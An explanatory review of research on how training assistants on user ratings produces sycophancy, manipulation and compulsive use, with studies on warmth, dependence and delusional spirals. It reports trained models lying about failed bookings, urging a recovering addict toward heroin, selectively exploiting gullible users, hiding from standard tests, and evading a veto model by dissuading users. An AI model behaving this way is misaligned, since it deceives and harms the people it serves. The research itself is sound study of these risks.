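In one set of conversations, users described a destructive urge and rewarded replies that supported it. After an overdose, a chef named Albaro had promised his wife he would stay clean. A food critic was coming that night, and he asked whether he could take a little heroin to get through the service. The trained model told him that heroin brought out his creative genius and that a small hit was "a great idea". In another set, the model learned to tell users their booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed.

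Albaro already wanted heroin, so the model was feeding an existing want. In a third set of conversations, the model came closer to creating one. Users were undecided about doing something harmful for the first time, and those who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users more likely to go ahead. When one user was unsure about skipping a dose of transplant medication, the model said that missing one wouldn't make much difference. The user skipped it and came back delighted.

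The researchers next had only 2% of users reward harmful replies, and let the model see notes on each user's history and character. It learned to behave well with almost everyone but harmfully with the 2%. For example, a chef named Mateo asked for help with his temper after shouting at his sous chef and snapping at his wife. When the notes described an independent man, the model praised his courage and suggested looking for the causes of his anger. When they described a gullible man, it told him that his staff and family were weak and that his wife should be more submissive. In further trials, half the users were exploitable, and the model could often identify them from subtle differences in their first message, or from their second message if the first contained no clues.

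The objective rewards such targeting, because flattery lowers approval among sensible users and raises it among the rest. Training on paid annotators' ratings carries less of this risk, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge it, whereas an assistant with a memory has a good deal of information about Ruth.

As one of two kinds of remedy, Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into each round of training, up to three-quarters of the data. The harmful behaviour hardly decreased, but the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language improved, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the remedy was working. Even without the safety examples, the tests often failed to identify the harmful models, and the model that targeted the 2% scored the same as before training.

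They also had a second model veto harmful conversations before the first was trained on them. This often helped, but no version worked best in every task. It backfired in the booking task, where the vetoes stopped the model from lying about bookings, so it learned to talk users out of booking instead. One user wanted a weekend pass to a film festival but worried about reading subtitles. After the booking tool failed, the model agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested watching a trailer first. Such a response is harder to catch than a lie because it sounds like considerate advice. In the conversations about destructive urges, the vetoes removed much of the harmful material, but the model learned to be harmful from the borderline conversations that got through.

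The model was small by current standards, and no real person took part. The simulated users rewarded harm because the researchers had instructed them to. Williams and colleagues reply that the 2% result requires only a few real users to behave this way, which is plausible, and that a trial with real people in danger would be hard to justify. They also expected planning over more turns to increase harm, but training over as many as ten turns was unstable and produced no clear increase. The experiment therefore supports the claim that training on user ratings can lead a model to exploit people, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens.

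### What real users reward

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on how people rate. They fine-tuned a Llama model of the same size on ratings that 1,500 people had given to chatbot replies two years earlier. They brought back 530 of those people, from 52 countries, to chat with four models without knowing which was which. People rated the two fine-tuned versions about four and six points higher, out of 100, than the original. On a ten-point scale, an AI grader scored the fine-tuned models 0.50 higher for sycophancy and 0.63 higher for inclination to act like a friend.

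The same models also became more specific, by 0.46 points. With length and the other traits held constant, each extra point of specificity went with a rating 4.9 points higher, compared with 2.3 for sycophancy and 1.1 for acting like a friend. Multiplying each trait's increase by these figures gives about 2.2 points of improvement for greater specificity and about 1.1 for greater sycophancy. So most of what these people rewarded was probably good for them, and a developer who threw out the ratings would lose that benefit. The sessions averaged 52 minutes, which is too short to show how the friendliness would affect someone like Ruth.

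The study also used GPT-4o to simulate each participant and rank the same conversations. It picked the participant's favourite model 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. When the simulated users held their own conversations, they valued friend-like behaviour less than real people did. Simulations like the one by Williams and colleagues may therefore understate how much people reward an assistant that seeks a relationship with them.

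*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found a similar pattern in real user ratings. It examined conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that Claude might disempower people in ways they would regret. A small share showed such signs, but conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received thumbs-ups at an above-average rate. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers did not reliably discourage responses with this potential. The study notes that some people may simply like to defer to the assistant.

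*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a formal reason why reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the general method of training on people's judgments, can magnify such a tendency. Sycophancy grows if sycophantic answers are a larger share of the high-scoring answers than of all the answers the model would give before this training. Suppose 20% of a model's answers agree with a user's mistake, but 40% of its top-scoring answers do. Training toward the top-scoring answers then pushes the rate from 20% toward 40%, even though most top-scoring answers are honest.

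Studies disagree about how much of the sycophancy in actual models comes from this kind of training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) attributes part of the disagreement to measurement. Researchers often count how many answers a model changes when a user objects. That number depends both on how strongly the objection moves the model and on how firmly the model held its answer. Later training stages mostly affect the firmness.

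OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-documented case in a deployed product. According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began restoring the previous version on April 28, four days after it started releasing the update.

OpenAI still considers thumbs data useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour more agreeable answers, and OpenAI thinks this preference probably amplified the sycophancy. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company has seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but has no evidence that it does so generally. Its pre-release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and the results of its other tests looked good.

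This was OpenAI's own early assessment, and it doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes. Still, the unease of the company's expert testers turned out to be a better guide than users' ratings, and OpenAI has since said it will block a release over such concerns even when the ratings look good.

A failure in Meta's chat characters was easier to catch. Nie and colleagues found that, for the twelfth version, the reward model based on user traffic scored the new model higher more than 70% of the time, while actual engagement fell. The characters had also begun to overuse emojis. The team noticed the problem because it could compare predicted approval with what users did. That check works only when people use a product less as it gets worse, so it would miss Ruth's case, because she uses her assistant more.

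### Waiting for a later judgment

In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily when it collects feedback. But according to *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models that serve well-being, companies can collect judgments of single sessions cheaply, but rarely measure later outcomes and struggle to turn them into a training signal. If Ruth sleeps badly in March, it is hard to tell which of the assistant's several hundred replies should be scored lower.

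Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, avoided the wait by simulating the outcome. Their assistant advised shoppers who each had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and it could see product details that they couldn't. In ordinary training, a simulated shopper rated the advice straight after the conversation. In the new method, the shopper rated it only after deciding what to buy and learning from another model whether the product met the requirement.

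The timing of a rating matters because an immediate rating partly reflects how satisfied the shopper expects to be, and the assistant can inflate that expectation. If it falsely claims that a television has 8K resolution, it can earn a good rating as long as the shopper hasn't unpacked the television. Using a simulated outcome removes the reward for such claims, because the outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant told the shopper. Even when the simulation is wrong, the assistant can't bias it in its own favour.

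Liang and colleagues then tested both versions on 200 people. Satisfaction right after the conversation was almost equal.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the first row would have seen no reason to prefer the second assistant. The result is strong evidence that the timing of feedback matters, at least for shopping. But the researchers gave each shopper a fixed requirement at the start. Their method corrects a false belief about whether a product will satisfy a want, and it wasn't built for cases where the assistant changes the want.

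Work from 2026 has extended the time scale, but studies with real users have mostly measured outcomes other than well-being. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes how Pinterest trained its recommendations on users' later actions as well as their first click. In live trials lasting three to four weeks, the method produced statistically significant gains in engagement. The measures included successful sessions, which Pinterest chose partly because they correlate with how often people come back, so Ruth's month would count as an improvement by that standard.

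In *Loneliness as a Case Study for Social Reward Misalignment*, Adorno, Moharir and Kandala trained some agents for well-being and others for engagement, though only in a simulation. The simulated person's loneliness drifts over time, and repeated short-term comfort causes harm that accumulates. Agents trained on engagement learned to give immediate relief without reducing the loneliness. Because the simulation assumed that repeated comfort is harmful, the result shows that engagement training won't avoid such harm, but not that comfort from a chatbot has this effect on people.

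In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to ask people to rate chatbot conversations twice, once after the conversation and again after a related event. For example, if someone plans a trip with ChatGPT and a booking confirmation arrives by email, the extension asks whether they would now rate the conversation differently. Eight people used it for two weeks and gave a second rating to 71 of 182 conversations. When they changed their rating of how much they trusted an answer, they mostly lowered it, often after checking other sources. Eight people are too few to show how common this is, and the researchers didn't train a model on the new ratings. The method also depends on a recognizable event, such as the arrival of a confirmation email, which a late-night chat doesn't produce.

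Asking Ruth about last night's chat in the morning might still help, since she would be tired and no longer looking at the notification. It would help less with the man who thinks his colleague is plotting against him, because if the assistant has spent a month agreeing with him, he will still rate it highly in the morning. Carroll and colleagues found the same problem with Bob. If only his final judgment counts, the best plan is to turn him into a conspiracy theorist, even when the system plans only one step ahead.

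## Recognizing compulsive use

A developer can't tell from ratings and return visits whether Ruth's use has become compulsive. Changes over several weeks may be more informative. If wanting can outlast liking in chatbot users, people should enjoy an assistant less over time while finding it harder to give up. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in a four-week randomized trial with 2,028 adults in the UK, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*.

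### A month with a warmer or colder AI

The trial varied how strongly an AI sought a relationship with its user. A relationship-seeking AI jokes, expresses feelings, claims to have had experiences, confides in the user and shows care for the connection. Users can persuade a model to ignore instructions to behave this way, so Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal activity as it reads a conversation.

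They trained the vector on about 16,000 examples, each pairing a warm reply with a distant one. Adding the vector makes the warm reply more likely, and subtracting it makes the distant reply more likely. If A is the model's normal activity at one of its middle layers and v is the vector, the steered model continues from

A + λv

where λ (lambda) sets the dose. The trial used five doses: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. In a separate test at slightly stronger doses, simulated users asked the AI to change its manner halfway through a conversation. The steered model's warmth moved by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, while models that relied on instructions moved by about four points.

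The study randomly assigned each participant one dose, a subject to discuss (emotional topics or British policy), and an AI that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. They talked with it for five to ten minutes every weekday and then rated it from 0 to 100. On Fridays they also answered questions about attachment. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

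In the first session, people rated the warm versions (λ above 0) 11 points more engaging than the cold ones (λ below 0) on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the month, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19 points per session. So less than half of the narrowing came from people tiring of the warm versions. People rated the warm and cold versions almost equally helpful.

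Sadness at parting moved in the opposite direction. To measure what they call separation distress, Kirk and colleagues asked participants every Friday how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Separation distress averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions. It rose by about 2 points a week overall, and faster with warmer versions. By the end, people who had used a warm version were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A single session had no such effect a month later.

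Losing the first excitement while growing more attached is normal in a friendship. But friends usually come to understand each other better, whereas these participants felt less understood by the AI as the month went on, especially if it was warm.

Liking, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at a warmth dose of 0.5, and the full dose put people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. They estimated that the median model from 2025 behaved like a dose of 0.28, which is closer to the dose at which attachment peaked than to the full dose.

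The warm versions improved people's mood right after a conversation, though this benefit shrank over the month. They made no detectable difference to depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection or general well-being. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with the single-session group, the policy group improved and the emotional group stayed the same. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional conversations may have taken time away from activities that could have done people more good, although participants were not randomly assigned between the two studies.

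### Four profiles

Averages can't show whether the same people liked the AI less and missed it more, so Kirk and colleagues fitted one trend to each person's daily liking ratings and another to their weekly sadness ratings. They then sorted people by the direction of the two trends.

| | Sadness at parting rose | Sadness at parting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

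Kirk and colleagues treat sadness as a measure of wanting. They therefore describe the 23.0% as wanting the AI more while liking it less, and call this a sign that dependency is forming.

To express how much a warm AI adds to this risk, they used the number needed to harm, a measure from epidemiology. It is the number of people who must be exposed to something for one extra person to be affected:

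number needed to harm = 1 / (risk if exposed − risk if not exposed)

For every 23 people, about one more had the dependency profile with a warm AI than with a cold one, a difference of about 4.3 percentage points. Together with the reported odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that about 25% of people with a warm AI had the profile, against 21% of people with a cold one. The difference between people who discussed emotional topics and those who discussed policy was also about one in 23. Between people who discussed emotional topics with a warm AI and those who discussed policy with a cold one, the difference was about one in 11, or roughly 27% against 18%.

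The number 11 is less alarming than it sounds, because those percentages show that the profile was also common among people who spent a month debating policy with a cold, formal AI. Most people who had the profile after using a warm AI would probably have had it anyway.

### Is sadness at parting a kind of wanting?

Kirk and colleagues asked a single question about sadness, which does not measure the cue-triggered pull that Berridge and Robinson call wanting. A person can be sad when a holiday ends without craving another one. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose their daily access and perhaps a small paid job. Pay might explain part of the rise across the whole trial, but it can't explain why people missed the warm versions more, since everyone earned the same hourly wage.

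The trial included one test of behaviour. At the end, participants learned that the servers would shut down, and they could either finish at once or spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI. 44% said goodbye, and the odds were about twice as high as after a single session. Those who said goodbye had an average sadness score of 66, compared with 36 for those who didn't, so the sadness question does predict actual behaviour. But participants said goodbye to warm and cold versions at about the same rate overall, partly because many also said goodbye to the coldest version. Some of these goodbyes may have been ordinary politeness.

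The profiles are also cruder than their names suggest. Someone whose liking slips from 80 to 79 while their sadness rises from 10 to 12 falls into the same group as someone who has come to dread the conversations and can't bear to lose them. Since sadness rose for about two-thirds of participants, a slight drop in liking was usually enough to put a person in the dependency group. The statistical tests also checked only for an increase in risk. With a two-sided test, the first figure of 23 would be on the edge of significance, with a p-value of about 0.05. The statistical evidence is much stronger for warm and emotional conversations combined.

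Participants also had a fixed appointment with the AI each weekday, so the trial couldn't show whether anyone would overuse it, for example by staying up with it until one in the morning. They were a sample of the general population. A third had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year, but only 4% did so daily. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that severe dependence means pursuing something despite harm, and that their participants showed no such harm. They think displacement may be a better description, meaning that the AI takes time from healthier activities.

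The trial is therefore good evidence that a warm AI can lose some of its appeal while people grow more attached to it, but weak evidence that four weeks of short conversations made anyone compulsive. A developer could use the same two questions to compare versions of a product across thousands of users, but falling appeal and rising attachment in Ruth's answers alone would mean little.

### Heavy use in the OpenAI and MIT studies

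In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, one of two linked studies from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, with no upper limit. The 981 people who completed the study averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged almost 28 minutes.

People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, spent less time with other people, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use. These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for each person's earlier scores. But participants chose how long to chat, so a lonely month could have caused the heavy use. The study also had no group without a chatbot. The scores were low, with average dependence after the first week at 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

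The topic of a conversation was a poor guide to dependence. At average levels of use, people assigned personal topics became slightly less dependent than people who could talk about anything. Among heavy users, impersonal topics, such as how historical events shaped technology, were associated with greater dependence. But in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, emotional topics increased people's reliance on the AI compared with policy debates. The two teams asked different questions and made different comparisons, so the results may not conflict. Still, this evidence gives little support to a system that flags Ruth because she talks about her feelings but ignores a man who spends three hours a night on Roman history.

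Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary use in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. They ran 25 automated classifiers over more than three million conversations. Each classifier is a language model answering a narrow question, such as whether the user is seeking support or the assistant is using a pet name. They also collected 4,076 survey replies and followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode.

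Even among these heavy users, most people almost never triggered most of the classifiers. The signs were concentrated in the top tenth, and a few people triggered a classifier in more than half of their conversations. Over time, most users' rates stayed level or fell, while a small group's rose. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the assistant or events in those people's lives had caused the increase. In the 28-day trial, too, the heaviest users were the ones whose dependence and problematic use clearly increased.

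These results suggest looking at a small minority of users, because an average over everyone would hide them. Heavy use can help find that minority, but it can't show who has a problem. Fang and colleagues cite gaming research in which heavily involved players fared better than lonely people who played casually. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (2026) makes the similar point that the same amount of chatbot use can mean casual enjoyment, a little extra reassurance, or a person's main way of managing distress.

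### Whether AI use can be an addiction

Some clinicians would already call the worst cases addiction. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, propose treating intensive chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction that might also worsen psychosis in vulnerable people. Users describe it in similar terms. PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* (2026) covers a study of users' own accounts, in which they said that the chatbot dominated their thoughts, that they had tried and failed to quit, and that they became distressed when they couldn't use it. These accounts show that the experience exists, but not how common it is, because they come from people who had already decided that they had a problem.

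When the company behind the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play, users reacted with grief, anger and distress. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (2026) compares these reactions to withdrawal, while noting that they may not amount to a diagnosis. But grief over a loss is not necessarily withdrawal, since people also grieve when a friend moves away. The comparison would be stronger if, after the distress, users had returned to use they had wanted to give up.

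*People are not becoming "AIholic"* argues against the label "ChatGPT addiction." It compares the worry to earlier panics over new technologies, and points out that researchers have built at least four questionnaires for ChatGPT addiction by adapting the criteria for drug and alcohol disorders. Questionnaires built this way can make any absorbing habit, such as learning the cello, look like an addiction.

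Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, describes the most recent review, which reached a similar conclusion. Writing in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots and found that the studies established neither a distinct addiction nor attachment in the full psychological sense. Such attachment would mean wanting to stay close to the AI, turning to it in distress, feeling secure enough because of it to explore the world, and suffering when separated from it. Sadness at parting meets only the last of these criteria. The reviewers also distinguish reliance from problematic use. Someone who turns to a chatbot for reassurance relies on it, but the use becomes problematic when they lose control of it, neglect other parts of life or continue despite real harm.

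The records of the review's original search were lost, so the team had to go back and check every source, and the final set of studies is not exhaustive. It includes only 12 studies, so the lack of proof may be partly due to how little research there was.

Some of the disagreement comes from measurement. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating* (2026) found eight studies of emotional dependence on AI, five of which used an addiction framework although they were studying attachment. The choice of measure can also greatly change the result. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a survey of 1,000 users in which 76% showed light to moderate dependence. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The first figure is about 500 times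 the second, most likely because the survey counted mild reliance while OpenAI looked for something much more serious.

Those sceptical of chatbot addiction as a diagnosis have the better case. Even a commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) that called it an existential threat to humanity said it was far too early to add it to the diagnostic manuals. But an assistant doesn't have to diagnose anyone, and both sides would agree that a person has a problem if they keep trying to stop using a chatbot and can't, and are losing sleep or work because of it.

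### The clinical markers

The closest thing to an official standard is the World Health Organization's definition of gaming disorder, in the eleventh revision of its International Classification of Diseases (ICD-11). According to the WHO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the disorder is a pattern of gaming with three features:

- impaired control over gaming
- increasing priority given to gaming, until it takes precedence over other interests and daily activities
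- continued or escalating gaming despite negative consequences.

The pattern must also significantly impair the person's life at home, at work, in education or in another important area, and it would normally have lasted at least twelve months.

Failed attempts to stop are strong evidence of impaired control, although this definition doesn't list them separately. They also help distinguish compulsion from enthusiasm, because enthusiasts rarely try to quit.

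Ruth would not qualify for a comparable diagnosis. She has been chatting late at night for a month, and losing an hour of sleep a night may not significantly impair her life. Clinicians set a high threshold because a diagnosis can lead to treatment and affect a person for years. Asking Ruth how she is sleeping is a much smaller decision, so an assistant need not wait for twelve months of serious impairment before doing it.

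### What an assistant can observe and what it must ask

An assistant with access to past conversations can find traces of each marker, but the traces usually have an innocent explanation that only the user can confirm or rule out.

| Marker | What an assistant might observe | What it would have to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Chats that continue long after the user says goodnight | Whether they meant to stop, and how often this happens |
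| Priority over other activities | Chats spreading into working hours or the night; mentions of cancelled plans | What they have given up, and whether they mind |
| Continuation despite harm | Returning after complaining of lost sleep or missed work | Whether the chats caused the harm |
| Failed attempts to stop | A deleted app reinstalled; a time limit set and then removed | Whether the gap was an attempt to quit |
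| Fading pleasure | Very little | How much they enjoyed recent chats compared with earlier ones |

Loss of control is the hardest of these to infer from behaviour because it depends on what the person intended. If Ruth typed "last one, then bed" at eleven and was still asking for stories two hours later, the log would contain evidence of it. Several nights like that would be better evidence than any total number of hours.

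An assistant also can't see what happens outside its conversations. Ruth might cut her chats to ten minutes and spend the rest of the night on another app, or she might have stopped calling her sister because they quarrelled. Asking her would help in both cases, though people sometimes play down a habit they are ashamed of. The assistant has to ask about more than how often she uses it, because questions about what she intended, what she gave up and whether she has tried to cut down correspond more closely to the clinical markers.

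### Why most flagged users may be false alarms

Suppose 2% of users use an assistant compulsively, and a developer builds a detector to identify them. Careful testing shows that it catches 80% of the people who have the problem (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of those who don't (its specificity). These numbers are invented, but that sensitivity and specificity would be respectable for a screening test.

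Out of 10,000 users, 200 have the problem, and the detector flags 160 of them. The other 9,800 don't, but it wrongly flags 5% of them, which is 490 people. The chance that a flagged user is a true case is therefore

160 / (160 + 490) ≈ 0.25

The detector is rarely wrong about any given person, but it screens so many healthy people that only about one flagged user in four has the problem. It also misses 40 people who need help.

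When a problem is rarer, a much larger share of a detector's flags are wrong. If OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% for heightened attachment were the true rate, the same detector would find 12 of the 15 people affected in every 10,000 and wrongly flag 499 others. Only about one in 43 flagged users would be a true case. For half of its flags to be correct, the detector would need a specificity of about 99.9%.

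OpenAI acknowledges the difficulty in the announcement that gave this estimate. It explains that catching a useful share of rare cases means tolerating some false positives, and that small differences in method can greatly change the reported rates. But it doesn't give its detector's sensitivity or specificity, so an outsider can't repeat the calculation with real figures. The 97% score in the same announcement measures how often the model replied suitably in difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, not how well the detector finds the right people among hundreds of millions.

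Phang and colleagues are similarly cautious about their classifiers. They checked each one against a small set of internal examples and use the results to describe groups, because a classifier can misjudge an individual conversation. Long conversations also gave the classifiers more chances to produce a false positive, a bias the team examined separately. Ruth's conversations are long, so false positives are more likely in her case.

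Expert judgment is an imperfect standard for testing a detector of compulsive use. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge whether its model's replies in sensitive conversations were desirable, they agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. Judging from a transcript whether a stranger's use is compulsive is probably no easier.

Repeated checks also increase the number of people wrongly flagged. If a detector with 95% specificity checked everyone weekly and its mistakes were independent, it would wrongly flag about 40% of unaffected users at least once in ten weeks. In practice the mistakes would fall repeatedly on the same people, so a night-shift nurse might be flagged every week.

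Asking a question can remove many of these false alarms. Suppose the assistant asks each of the 650 flagged users whether they have tried to cut down and failed. If 80% of the true cases say yes and only 10% of the others do, 128 true cases and 49 false ones remain, so nearly three in four have the problem. However, the assistant misses another 32 true cases because they don't say yes. The calculation assumes that people answer fairly honestly and that whatever misled the detector doesn't also affect their answers.

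How accurate a flag needs to be depends on what happens after it is raised. Three false flags for every correct one may be acceptable if the assistant only asks a friendly question, but not if the user loses access to the assistant.

### What monitoring costs in privacy

The best evidence of compulsive use is a pattern over weeks, so a detector needs a long record tied to one person. That record can be intimate, and Ruth may have told her assistant things she has told nobody else. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants' comfort with sharing personal thoughts with the AI averaged 68 out of 100, far above their scores for feeling understood by it or relying on it.

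Phang and colleagues show how a developer can limit the exposure. Automated classifiers labeled the conversations, no person read them, and the study kept only the category labels. But to follow people over time, the team had to link those labels to internal user accounts. A label such as "potentially dependent" on a named account is sensitive even without the conversation behind it. It would be awkward for the user if an employer, an insurer or an advertiser obtained it, and more so if the label were wrong.

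A mistaken flag does more harm when the information leaves the conversation. In its *Update on mental health related work*, OpenAI describes notifications that can go to a contact the user has chosen when the user may need support, and safety notifications that parents receive about teenagers. These are meant for distress and safety, where a missed case could be fatal, and the user has at least agreed to the chosen contact. If a developer used the detector described above to send similar alerts about compulsive use to a husband or a mother, three out of four would be false.

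Users who learn that an assistant is monitoring them for signs of dependence may also stop mentioning those signs. Ruth could leave out the lost sleep, and the detector would then be least accurate for the users most worried about being found out. A simpler design would record only when her chats start and end, keep the record on her phone, and show it to no one else. It would miss most of the markers in the table, but it would show her how late her chats ran each night over a month, which her ratings never did.

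## Recognizing approval that protects a false belief

A record of her late nights might help Ruth because she would probably believe it. It is harder to think of a record that would help Daniel, the man who believes a colleague is plotting against him. He sleeps well, enjoys talking to the assistant as much as ever and has never wanted to stop. His problem is how he treats anything that might prove him wrong.

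### How a belief closes

Daniel's state could have formed within a few weeks. He tells the assistant that a colleague, Priya, left him off an email on purpose, and the assistant replies that this does sound deliberate. This makes him surer. The next evening he states as fact that Priya is plotting against him and asks about her motives, and the assistant suggests several. When his sister points out that people often forget to copy each other, he decides she is naive, because the assistant has heard the whole story and agrees with him. When the assistant later asks whether Priya might just have been busy, Daniel takes the question as a betrayal and gives the response a thumbs-down.

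Daniel need not be foolish or ill to grow more confident in a false belief. It makes sense to become more confident when an independent adviser agrees with you. His mistake is to think that the assistant's agreement is independent of what he told it.

### A model in which perfect reasoning fails

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, asked whether someone who reasons flawlessly could make the same mistake. Their simulated user is an ideal Bayesian, who gives a claim a probability and revises it exactly as probability theory requires. In Daniel's terms, the claim is that Priya is plotting. Suppose it is false, and that he starts at 50%. Each round of conversation has four steps:

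1. The user states an opinion at random, in proportion to his belief. At 60% confidence, he says there is a plot in 60% of rounds.
2. The bot privately draws two pieces of evidence. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing to the plot.
3. The bot reports one piece. With probability π (pi) it flatters, reporting whatever best supports the opinion the user just stated and inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it picks a piece at random and reports it honestly.
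4. The user updates his belief as though the bot were always honest.

The bot has no aim of persuading anyone of the plot. It only supports whatever the user said last.

Evidence for the plot is 3/5 likely if the plot is real and 2/5 likely if it isn't, so each such item multiplies Daniel's odds that the plot is real by (3/5)/(2/5) = 1.5. One item moves him from even odds to 1.5 to 1, or 60%, and a second moves him to 69%. An item against the plot divides his odds by 1.5. Once he has heard twelve more items for the plot than against it, his odds are 1.5¹², or about 130 to 1, and his confidence passes 99%, which Chandra and colleagues count as a catastrophic spiral.

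With an honest bot, each item has a 40% chance of supporting the plot, whatever Daniel thinks. If the bot flatters in 80% of rounds and his confidence is p, that chance becomes

0.8p + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8p + 0.08

At 50% confidence the chance is 48%, so the evidence still slightly favors the truth. The chance rises to 56% at 60% confidence and 80% at 90% confidence. A single misleading item at the start is enough to make the evidence favor the false belief.

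Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of flattery. Catastrophic spirals were very rare with an honest bot but significantly more common with one that flattered in just 10% of rounds. When the bot always flattered, half of the simulated users spiralled. A comparison bot that invented evidence at random also misled them, but less often at every level, so echoing the user does more harm than false information alone.

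Making the bot truthful helps but doesn't solve the problem, because a truthful flatterer can still choose which fact to mention. Only 40% of facts support the plot, but with two to choose from, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (3/5)² = 64%. If the bot always chose a fact that agreed with Daniel when it could, he would have to reach about 71% confidence by bad luck before the next fact was more likely than not to mislead him. Fewer users get that far, but spirals still become more common as flattery increases.

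Warning the user also helps. Chandra and colleagues modelled a user who knows that the bot may flatter and, while judging the claim, estimates how often it does. Spirals became much rarer, but they were still significantly more common than with the honest bot when the bot flattered in 10–50% of rounds. Above 50%, the flattery was obvious and the user stopped trusting the bot. When a warned user talked to the truthful bot, the user fell for selected facts more often than invented ones, probably because selection is harder to detect. Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe, also kept spiralling after he began to suspect his chatbot of flattering him.

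The simulation shows that spirals don't require bad reasoning, but it can't show how common they are. Its user has no sister to talk to and gets all his evidence from the bot. The bot's flattery rate is also fixed, so the model leaves out how Daniel's thumbs-down trains the assistant to stop asking questions. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) describes an extension by Gallacher in which the bot adjusts its sycophancy to the user's satisfaction, and spirals develop faster.

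Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested a similar idea on 557 people. Participants had to work out the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6, which was that all three are even. To someone who guesses "increasing by two," 8-10-12 feels like confirmation, but it teaches them nothing because it fits both the guess and the real rule. After three rounds, 29.5% of people who saw random even numbers had found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who used ordinary GPT-5.1 and a similar 8.4% of those who used a bot told to confirm their guesses. Both bots made people more confident. More people in the random group dropped out, which may have raised its success rate, but probably not enough to explain the fivefold difference from GPT-5.1.

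### Flattering advice about quarrels

Beliefs about other people are harder to check than a rule about numbers. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied advice on personal conflicts. They tested 11 language models, which endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The test included 2,000 posts in which Reddit users asked whether they were in the wrong and the community decided that they were. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of these posts.

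Three experiments with 2,405 people then measured the effects of such advice. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel and read a reply that either supported or criticized them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. According to a 2025 preprint with the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, one chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite.

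After the live chats, people who had talked to the flattering bot rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of being in the right, and half a point lower on willingness to apologize, make amends or change their behaviour. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received flattery apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism. The flattering replies mentioned the other person less often, which may partly explain these differences.

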